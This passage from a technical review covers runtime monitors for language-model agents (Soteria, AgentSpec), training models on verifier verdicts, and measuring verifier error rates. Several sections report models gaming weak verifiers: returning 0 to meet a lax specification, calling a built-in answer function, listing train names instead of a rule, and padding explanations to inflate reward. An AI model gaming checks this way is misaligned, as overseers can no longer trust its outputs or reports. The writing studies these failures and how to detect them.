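He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models, and no run broke a formalised rule. In every combination of model and benchmark, the best existing method allowed violations in at least 7 per cent of tasks. The table shows the safe success rate and cost per task for Claude Opus 4.6. The existing monitors are AgentSpec and two others.

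| Tasks | No monitor | Best existing monitor | Soteria | Cost of the other methods | Cost of Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32–0.34 | $0.80 |
| Shop (114) | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.35–0.38 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.90–0.98 | $0.43 |

The 56 per cent figure on airline tasks comes from AgentSpec. Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. The file and document tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper than the other methods on them.

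Part of the improvement came from telling the agent when to act. Without a monitor, Opus 4.6 took the required action, such as exchanging an item, in only 57 per cent of the shop tasks that needed one. It often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a person. With Soteria's plan, it always took the required action.

Opus 4.6 still completed fewer of the file and document tasks with Soteria (18.6 per cent) than without a monitor (30.2 per cent, including runs that broke rules).

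To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks, using two smaller models:

| Configuration | Safe success, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 32% |
| With proof | 46% | 32% |
| With proof and reusable sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 60% | 62% |

Proof without the monitor added one successful task in 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini, probably because the agents didn't always follow their plans. The monitor made the largest difference, but AgentSpec, which uses a monitor without a plan, did less well than the monitor and proved plan together, reaching 50 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and 36 per cent with Gemini. No configuration combined the monitor with an unproved plan, so the experiment can't show how much proof adds to a monitor.

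Soteria's advantage may also be smaller for weaker models. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged a safe success rate of 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec averaged 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The perfect record on rules depends on formulas that people checked and corrected. Formalising the written rules took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas. He and colleagues corrected some of these and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company that installs such a monitor should expect to do the same.

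Someone deploying Soteria must also decide how closely the agent has to follow the plan. In strict mode, the agent can take only the steps the plan allows at that point. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode may block the harmless lookup. Guided mode permits any call that breaks no rule, so the agent can answer both requests.

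## Training the model on verifier verdicts

Checking and blocking leave the language model unchanged, so it may propose the same bad plan again. Developers can also train the model on a verifier's verdicts, which makes it more likely to propose good candidates.

### Turning a verdict into a training signal

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model generates candidate y for task x, and let v(x, y) be the verdict, 1 or 0.

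*Imitation* keeps the accepted candidates and trains the model to reproduce them, by minimising

−Σ v(x, y) log π(y | x).

The candidates can come from the model itself, a stronger model or a planner. Rejected candidates have no effect.

*Preference training* uses pairs in which the verifier ranks one candidate, y⁺, above another, y⁻. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

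−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. The pair is useful even if neither candidate is fully correct.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the verdict as a reward r and maximises its expected value over the candidates that the model currently generates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples K candidates for the same task and gives each one the score

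Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes candidates with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

### One verdict or credit for each step

Suppose the model proposes four truck plans: the correct eight-step plan, the faulty plan from the introduction, and two plans that begin with an impossible action. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, GRPO gives the correct plan a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The faulty plan has only one misplaced action, but it gets the same score as the two that begin with an impossible action. GRPO applies the score to the whole text of a plan, so it also makes the faulty plan's correct first step, driving to A, less likely.

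If all four plans fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that a group contains both passes and failures as

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ,

if each candidate passes independently with probability p. With eight candidates and a pass rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups teach the model anything.

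Credit for each step provides more information. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use a five-level scale: 0 for an impossible action, 0.25 for one that makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 for one that forces the plan to return to an earlier state, 0.75 for other detours and 1 for an action on a shortest plan. On this scale, the faulty truck plan gets these scores:

| Step | Action | Possible? | Score |
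|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive(D, A) | yes | 1 |
| 2 | load(p1, A) | yes | 0.75 |
| 3 | drive(A, B) | yes | 0.5 |
| 4 | load(p2, B) | no | 0 |

The score first drops at step 2, whereas a validator checking each step would find no fault until step 4. But this finer scale requires an optimal planner, which takes much more computation to run than a validator.

Rewarding each step that can be carried out would also be easy to exploit, because a truck could keep earning reward by driving back and forth between D and A forever. *SafeGen-LLM* avoids this by sorting plans by type of failure. Plans earn extra reward for progress within each type, but a plan with a more serious type of failure always scores below one with a milder type.

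### Training on ranked candidates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of preference training. Llama 2 7B wrote instructions for driving tasks, such as turning right at a traffic light. A program converted each answer into a controller, and NuSMV checked the controller against 15 temporal logic rules in a model of the road. When two answers to the same task were compared, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred answer, y⁺. After DPO on about 3,000 pairs, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60 to over 90 per cent.

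Before training, one controller checked for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned right. NuSMV found that the light could turn red and a car could arrive while the controller was checking for pedestrians. The controller that the model wrote after training satisfied all the rules.

Scoring a controller by the number of rules it satisfies treats every rule as equally important, so a controller that breaks one vital rule scores higher than one that breaks two minor ones. The rules must also require progress, because a car that stops and never moves again would satisfy all five of Yang and colleagues' example rules.

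Preference training can also improve translation into PDDL. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, each reference file served as y⁺, and a program damaged copies of it to produce candidates for y⁻. A validator and a planner then selected the copies that had no plan or a much worse one. The planner only had to run before training.

The models learned first by imitation and then from these pairs. Among files with valid syntax, the share that a planner could solve rose from 24.8 to 77.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 37.5 to 29.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper gives no separate results for the preference stage, so that stage's contribution is unclear. The way pairs are chosen can also miss errors. For example, a damaged file in which p2 already starts at A describes the wrong task, but it would never become a y⁻ because its plan is shorter than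 the reference's.

### Training on checked reasoning

PDDL-Instruct, which Verma, La and colleagues (2025) describe in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trains a model to write out the state before and after each action. In the first phase, the model learns from explanations of why plans are valid or invalid. In the second, it writes its own plans with all the intermediate states, and VAL checks them. The loss for a step is

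|s △ s*| + 0.1 f,

where s is the state the model wrote, s* is the correct state, and s △ s* is the set of facts on which they differ. The penalty f is 0 for a valid action, 1 for an unmet precondition or a wrong effect, and 1.5 for a missed goal. A second stage of training penalises invalid plans as a whole. The model goes through up to 15 rounds of planning, checking and training.

The table shows how many of 100 test tasks in each domain Llama-3-8B solved.

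| Training | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Both phases, VAL says only valid or invalid | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both phases, VAL gives details | 94 | 64 | 79 |

Detailed feedback helped most when the names were disguised. The formulas count discrete mistakes, and the paper doesn't explain how training converts these counts into weight updates, so the method is hard to reproduce.

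The explanations need checking as well as the plans. One published training example correctly rejects a Blocksworld plan, but then presents this sequence as correct: pick up block a, stack it on b, pick up b and stack it on c. The third step fails because b can't be picked up while a is on top of it. Running VAL on every plan in the training text would have caught the mistake.

Pisano and Navigli used step-level verdicts to train *process reward models*, which score the steps of another model's reasoning. At each state along an optimal plan, their program tried random actions and used the planner Fast Downward to rate each one on the five-level scale. Templates then turned the actions into English. This produced about a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, without human labelling.

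They added this data to PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions whose steps people had labelled. They then tested whether the reward models could identify the first wrong step in a solution, or classify the solution as correct if there was none. The table gives the harmonic mean of each model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without planning data | With planning data | Llama-3.1-8B, without planning data | With planning data |
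|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 60.6 | 62.9 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Science, medicine and logic (MR-Ben) | 27.6 | 33.5 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Planning, domains used in training | 54.6 | 90.8 | 50.2 | 94.5 |
| Planning, unseen domain | 25.7 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 79.1 |

The gains outside planning are modest, and some may come from having more training data of any kind. The result is also a learned score, so a model trained against it can over-optimise it.

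### Whether the gains carry over to unseen domains

In the clearest test of plan generation, training did not transfer to new domains. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on planner-written examples from ten planning domains. After three passes through the examples, 82.9 per cent of its plans for new tasks in those domains were valid, but none of its plans for 500 tasks from two other domains were.

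They also trained a version with GRPO, using VAL's verdict as the reward. Training started from a model that had already made one pass through the examples, because the original model succeeded too rarely to learn from rewards. After half a pass of GRPO, the share of valid plans in the ten domains rose from 51.9 to 80.1 per cent, but it was still zero on the unseen domains. Reinforcement learning needed fewer passes than imitation but took no less time overall, because the model had to generate several plans for each task and VAL had to check them.

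On the unseen domains, the models mostly chose possible actions but went in loops. They had apparently learned to respect preconditions but not to work towards an unfamiliar goal. The reward may have contributed to this. A valid plan scored 1, an executable plan that missed the goal scored 0.1, and a plan with an unmet precondition scored −0.1, so an aimless but executable plan scored higher than a nearly correct one with a single impossible step. But models trained only by imitation also produced aimless plans, so the reward can't be the main cause. A larger model or more domains might give a different result.

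The other experiments provide weaker or narrower evidence:

- Verma and colleagues say that PDDL-Instruct generalises across domains, but they report results for only three and don't say which of them the model saw in training. Disguised Blocksworld also has the same structure as Blocksworld.
- Yang and colleagues found improvements on driving tasks that they had left out of training, but the rules were the same.
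- The process reward models improved greatly on an unseen domain about moving between rooms. They had to judge steps there, which may transfer more easily than finding a plan.
- The translation model from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization* never trained on Blocksworld. With repairs, it wrote files that a planner could solve for 87.3 per cent of 600 disguised Blocksworld tasks. The paper doesn't give the untrained model's score on these tasks, so the gain from training is unknown.

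A developer whose agent will work in new domains should therefore test it on domains that were absent from training, not just on new tasks in familiar domains.

### Fewer retries, but no guarantee

A model trained on verifier verdicts should need fewer retries. Tan trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to write Dafny programs, giving it up to four attempts per task. The reward for success on attempt t was 0.75ᵗ⁻¹, so earlier success received a larger reward. On tasks held out from training, the average number of attempts fell from 3.86 to 3.14, and the share of tasks with a verified program rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent.

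Training mostly improved the model's first attempts rather than its use of feedback. In the logged test runs, 87 of the 90 verified programs passed on the first attempt, and the other three passed after a failure. After a failed attempt, the model often submitted an almost empty program.

A trained model can still produce invalid plans. After PDDL-Instruct, 6 of 100 plans for Blocksworld problems and 36 of 100 for disguised versions of them were invalid. Any guarantee that a plan is valid still comes from the verifier that checks it, and Verma and colleagues recommend combining their method with an external verifier.

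### How training finds gaps in the specification

Keeping the same verifier in place doesn't protect against gaps in its specification. For example, if the truck's specification omits the precondition "empty", the faulty plan gets the same reward as the correct one, so training reinforces the faulty plan whenever the model generates it.

In Tan's first experiment, with a smaller Qwen model, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some of the specifications were so weak that the model could satisfy them without solving the problem. One programming problem required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

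Tan's program checked that the model hadn't changed the specification or switched off verification. Both shortcuts passed because they did neither. Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to screen a larger set of 2,334 tasks for weak or revealing specifications, and kept 1,149. Training on these was much harder, and the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

A rising reward can even hide a fall in quality. With a pass-or-fail verifier,

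average reward = P(correct and accepted) + P(wrong and accepted).

If the first term falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while the second rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the reward rises from 0.65 to 0.80. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses when training has this effect and reports a case in a language model.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their model had to name the facts that led a set of access rules to allow or block a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could compute exactly which facts mattered. The training reward came from a weaker verifier, which checked only whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra facts never lowered this reward, which reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one answer late in training, the model named eight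 facts when only three mattered. Training on the exact score raised that score to 0.871 on average.

### Testing with held-out rules and a second verifier

Testing a verifier before training starts can reveal some of its gaps. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The weaker verifier did so 20.8 per cent of the time, and a verifier that checked only the final decision did so 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The model almost always got the decision right, so the decision-only verifier provided no training signal in 137 of 150 steps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) instead tests verifiers with generated inputs to find defects such as accepting printed output as evidence that a program works.

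*Held-out rules* can reveal exploitation during training. Suppose the truck must deliver p2 first, keep a fuel reserve and finish at the depot. The prompt states all three rules, but the reward covers only the first two. A model checker tests samples of the model's plans against all three at regular intervals. If the reward rises while fewer plans finish at the depot, the model may be learning to satisfy the verifier at the expense of the user's other requirements. The prompt has to include the held-out rule, because otherwise the model might violate it only because the prompt left it out. Developers also shouldn't use the held-out results to choose which version of the model to keep, because that would make the rule part of the training signal.

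A *second verifier* checks the same outputs in a different way. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "it carries a red car". A model can pass a simple check by listing the eastbound trains by name. The second verifier renames the trains and cars and applies the same answer again, so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

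GPT-5-mini used such shortcuts 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of another model that differed only in the verifier used for the reward. The gap between the two verifiers' scores kept growing with the simple check but stayed near zero with the renaming check. The same test would suit a program that plans deliveries, because a program that relies on the name "p1" would fail when the package has another name.

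The second verifier can also show when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one model on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time. The model's quality on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. Another model, trained on verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, was still improving when training ended.

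If the second verifier finds a gap, developers can correct the specification or add the new check to the reward. If they add the check, the model can learn to exploit it too, so developers then need another check that was not used in training.

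## Measuring the verifier and the whole system

If the language model is rarely right, most of the candidates that pass the verifier will be wrong, even when the verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct candidates and only 5 per cent of wrong ones.

### The share of accepted candidates that are correct

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Candidates that are correct and accepted make up pt of the total, and those that are wrong but accepted make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

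pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, 10,000 candidates give these results:

| p | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The odds that a candidate is correct start at p/(1 − p), and an acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 19 here. When few candidates are correct, reducing f helps much more than raising t. With p = 0.01, accepting every correct candidate would raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct only from 16 to 17 per cent, but cutting f to 0.005 would raise it to 66 per cent.

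Stechly and colleagues' measurements of GPT-4's error rates as a verifier show how much p matters. The ratio t/f was 7.6 in the Game of 24 and 4.6 in Blocksworld, so GPT-4 was better at verifying Game of 24 answers than Blocksworld plans. But it solved only 5 per cent of the Game of 24 puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 40 per cent of the Blocksworld tasks. If the error rates carry over to those first attempts, about 29 per cent of the accepted Game of 24 answers and about 75 per cent of the accepted Blocksworld plans would be correct.

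### Why more attempts don't raise it

Suppose the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to be correct, an acceptance on the fiftieth attempt is no more trustworthy than one on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most n attempts as

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

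The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as n grows, but the first factor, the share from the previous formula, stays the same. With p = 0.10, the system returns a correct answer 9.5 per cent of the time after one attempt and 53 per cent after ten, and more attempts cannot raise this above 68 per cent.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes late acceptances less reliable. Suppose that p is 0.5 for half of the tasks and 0.01 for the other half. Of the candidates that pass on the first attempt, 87 per cent are correct. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and 18 per cent of the candidates that pass are correct.

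### The research on repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that with repeated sampling, the share of tasks with at least one correct answer keeps growing over thousands of attempts. It also reported that software tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Finding the correct answer among the attempts is a separate problem. Iyengar notes that on one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B eventually produced a correct answer to 98 per cent, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43 per cent.

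*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of imperfect tests on short Python problems. It used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

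They also calculated how many attempts a system should make if a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one loses C points. Another attempt raises the expected score only if more than C/(1 + C) of the newly accepted candidates are correct, which is 80 per cent for C = 4. In the example with easy and hard tasks, that share is 87 per cent on the first attempt, 81 on the second and 72 on the third, so the system should stop after two. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at C = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in their main comparison, even if the attempts themselves were free. At lower values of C, the best number was much higher for some models. Their experiments covered only coding tasks with tests written by people, and they assumed that the tests never reject a correct program.

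Iyengar accepts that there is a ceiling but argues that no fixed number of attempts suits every system. Iyengar instead proposes labelling a small pilot sample and using it to choose the model, the number of attempts and the strictness of the verifier. Across seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. For example, when the agent had only one attempt, using a language model to filter software patches reduced success from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the filter rejected correct patches that the agent could not then replace. In these figures, a wrong patch and no patch count as equally bad, so the filter might still be worthwhile where a wrong patch is worse than none.

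Asking a judge repeatedly helps only if doing so raises t/f. On one mathematics benchmark, taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment raised t from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent but also raised f from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, so t/f fell slightly. On a set of difficult science questions, nine judgments raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidates.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass if they came from stronger models, with f rising from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If t = 1 for both models, and a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 while a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, then about 12 per cent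 of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong but only 3 per cent of the strong model's. Because f varies between language models, a developer who switches to a new one has to measure f again.

### Estimating the real false acceptance rate

A sound verifier has f = 0 only relative to its specification, so a gap in the specification, such as a missing precondition, can still let faulty plans through. In practice, the rate that matters is the share of plans that pass the check but fail in the real world. Two methods help estimate it.

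The first is to plant errors. For the truck, a developer can take correct plans, delete a step, swap two steps or change a destination, and count how many of the damaged plans pass. Someone has to confirm that each change causes a failure, because some changes are harmless. An extra trip to A and back at the end, for example, matters only if the plan has to be short. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested faulty and strict versions of three checkers this way. The faulty versions accepted 83 per cent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 per cent of wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. The faulty mathematics checker passed many answers because the right number appeared before the wrong final answer.

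Planted errors can also expose a weak specification. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) made small changes to programs that the verifier Dafny had accepted, then looked for changed programs that still passed. One program was supposed to return every element that two lists have in common. Deleting a block of code made it always return an empty list, but it still passed because the specification required only that every returned element be in both lists. They examined by hand 284 of the changes that still passed, from a set of 794 programs, and found five weak specifications. A change can also pass because it doesn't affect what the program does.

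*SpecRL* (2026) applies this idea by scoring a specification on the share of planted wrong outputs it rejects. Testing with planted errors can miss programs that pass by calling the specification's own test, so *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) also searches the code for such calls.

The rate for planted errors is not the real f, because a language model makes different mistakes, often more plausible ones. The second method is therefore to have people review a random sample of accepted outputs. This directly measures the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, e. If the verifier accepts a share s of all candidates, then

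f = e × s / (1 − p).

For example, if e is 32 per cent, s is 14 per cent and p is 10 per cent, then f is about 5 per cent. Estimating p also requires a sample of rejected outputs, and the same sample gives t.

The measured error rate depends on what counts as wrong. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a stricter online judge rejected 4 (1.85 per cent) of 216 repaired programs that had passed the original tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed a benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They judged whether they would merge the code, which requires more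 than correct output. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after criticism.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Four failures in 216 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.5 to 4.7 per cent. If reviewers find no errors in n outputs, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so they need to check about 300 outputs without finding an error to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent.

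Reviewers make mistakes too. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two people checked 15 accepted patches that language models had flagged as wrong. One agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12. A concrete input on which the program fails is better evidence than an opinion, and the study turned such inputs into new tests.

Making a verifier less strict can raise f. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real software projects often reject correct solutions because developers wrote them to check one particular change. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) relaxed such tests on 30 tasks. For one of the two models, t rose from 32 to 66 per cent and f rose by 16.2 percentage points. Unless f started above about 15 per cent, this lowered t/f, so an accepted patch became less likely to be correct even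 though the average of the two accuracies improved.

### Five tests, in order

If a complete system does badly, its overall score doesn't show which part is at fault. Testing the parts first makes that score easier to interpret.

1. **The verifier alone.** Measure t and f on labelled candidates, including mistakes from the language model that the system will use. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also reports the share of tasks on which a set of tests reproduces the original fault, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every correct one. Averages can hide a verifier that is too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.
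2. **The language model alone.** Run it several times on each task to measure p and how much p varies. Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average in Iyengar's data. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 per cent, but the actual figure was 61 per cent.
3. **The planner alone.** Give it the same tasks and a fixed time limit. If it solves them all, as Fast Downward did in the SafeInferCom experiment, the language model may be unnecessary. If a language model writes the PDDL, run the planner on a version written by an expert as well. The difference shows how much the translation costs.
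4. **Resampling without feedback.** Use the same verifier and the same number of tokens, but start every attempt from the original prompt.
5. **The full system.** Then remove one part at a time. Each combination matters, since Soteria's tests, for example, never paired the monitor with an unproved plan and so couldn't isolate the value of the proof.

Developers often skip the fourth test, and skipping it can make feedback look more useful than it is. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave two models four chances to prove mathematical statements in Lean after a failed attempt. The table shows how many statements the models proved with different prompts.

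| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| The error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

Adding the correct error message to the failed proof more than doubled Qwen's score. But showing the model the failed proof had lowered its score, largely because the model copied from it. Plain retries did at least as well as any form of feedback. Repair also used far more tokens. With 200,000 tokens per run on a separate set of 11 problems for each model, its solve rate was lower than that of plain retries by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. The Qwen difference could be due to chance.

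Feedback helps in some tasks. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 87 per cent of Blocksworld tasks when a sound verifier reported the first fault in each plan, compared with 72 per cent from 25 plain samples. In the Game of 24, plain sampling did better, at 42 per cent compared with 38 per cent with feedback.

### What to measure in the full system

The main measure is the safe success rate. Tasks on which the system abstains still count in the total, because otherwise it could improve its score by refusing every difficult task. The test should also include some impossible tasks, for which abstaining is the right answer.

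An evaluation has to measure task success with something other than the system's own verifier. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap they found if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them.

Results tables should list abstentions and wrong results in separate columns. Suppose system A completes 70 of 100 tasks safely, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10, while system B completes 60, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 38. A has the higher safe success rate. But if a correct result scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −4 and an abstention scores 0, A's total is 70 − 80 = −10 and B's is 60 − 8 = 52.

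Cost should be measured per safe success and should include failed attempts, verifier calls and the time people spend on abstentions. For delay, the slowest 5 per cent of tasks matter as well as the median, because retries and planner timeouts mostly affect the slow tasks. Published figures are of little help. Dantas and colleagues found that overhead was not quantified for five of the six runtime systems they compared.

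A measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 3 points with 1,000. Running every version of the system on the same tasks makes small differences easier to detect.

### How common faults appear in the numbers

| Fault | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| The specification omits a rule | The verifier does well on planted errors that break the written rules, but reviewers find many accepted outputs wrong |
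| The verifier is too strict | t is low, and the system abstains on tasks that the language model alone gets right |
| The verifier receives the wrong input | t and f are good in the separate test, but the full system accepts many wrong results |
| The language model can't do some of the tasks | p is near zero on those tasks, and extra attempts add cost and false acceptances but few correct answers |
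| Feedback doesn't help | The full system does no better than resampling with the same number of tokens |
| Blocking leaves the agent stuck | The monitor blocks most bad actions, but the safe success rate stays low, as in the verifier-tax study |
| Training has exploited the verifier | The acceptance rate rises while the share of accepted outputs that reviewers approve falls |

It is easy to miss when a verifier receives the wrong input. *Grading the Graders* describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in the complete system because the language model had divided the problem incorrectly and given the verifier the wrong subproblems.

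Faults in a verifier are also easy to mistake for faults in the language model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own tests of coding agents, all but one of which were initially blamed on the model. Twenty-four of the defects rejected correct work. One of the two that accepted wrong work gave full marks to a 134-line program that was supposed to simulate fluids. The program only evaluated formulas printed in the task description and set its own error measure to zero.

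### How strong the published evidence is

Published results can suggest what to test, but few are reliable enough to predict how a new system will perform. In 2026, Dantas and colleagues published a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language model agents. They rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a method from medicine that rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rated the evidence very low for seven claims and moderate for two.

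"Very low" means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. It doesn't mean that the claim is false. Every rating started at high and dropped one level for each of these problems:

- limitations of the studies, such as unreleased code or only one family of models
- conflicting results
- tests in settings that differ from real use
- too little data, such as a single study or no confidence interval.

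The claim that Agentproof's structural checks are fast, for example, was marked down three levels to the lowest rating because the evidence came from one study of 18 workflows. The claim that language models correctly translate only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of planning tasks into PDDL also received the lowest rating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has since reached 79.7 per cent on a sample from the same benchmark. Neither of the two claims rated moderate shows that verification makes agents safer. The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety benchmark, and the second is that over 90 per cent of translations into temporal logic have valid syntax.

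The ratings apply to measured results. A proof that a plan validator is sound doesn't become more certain when more people test the validator, but whether the validator's specification fits a real task is still an empirical question.

The review has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and nobody registered the method in advance. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and screened 37 records by title and abstract. They agreed well with one another, but found 11 relevant records that the review had left out, ten of them published before the original search. They also judged three of the 38 included studies to be out of scope. Nobody repeated the full-text screening or data extraction.

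The ratings may also be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues say that readers who prefer this standard should lower every rating by one level. They didn't assess publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures. Their claim that enforcement reduces the safe success rate also goes further than the verifier-tax study supports, because that rate was already close to zero without enforcement.

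A developer can avoid most of these problems in an internal test by recording the exact model version and settings, repeating the runs, reporting margins of error and drawing the tasks from real use. The developer then needs to repeat the test whenever the model, the specification or the mix of tasks changes, because any of these changes can affect p, t or f.
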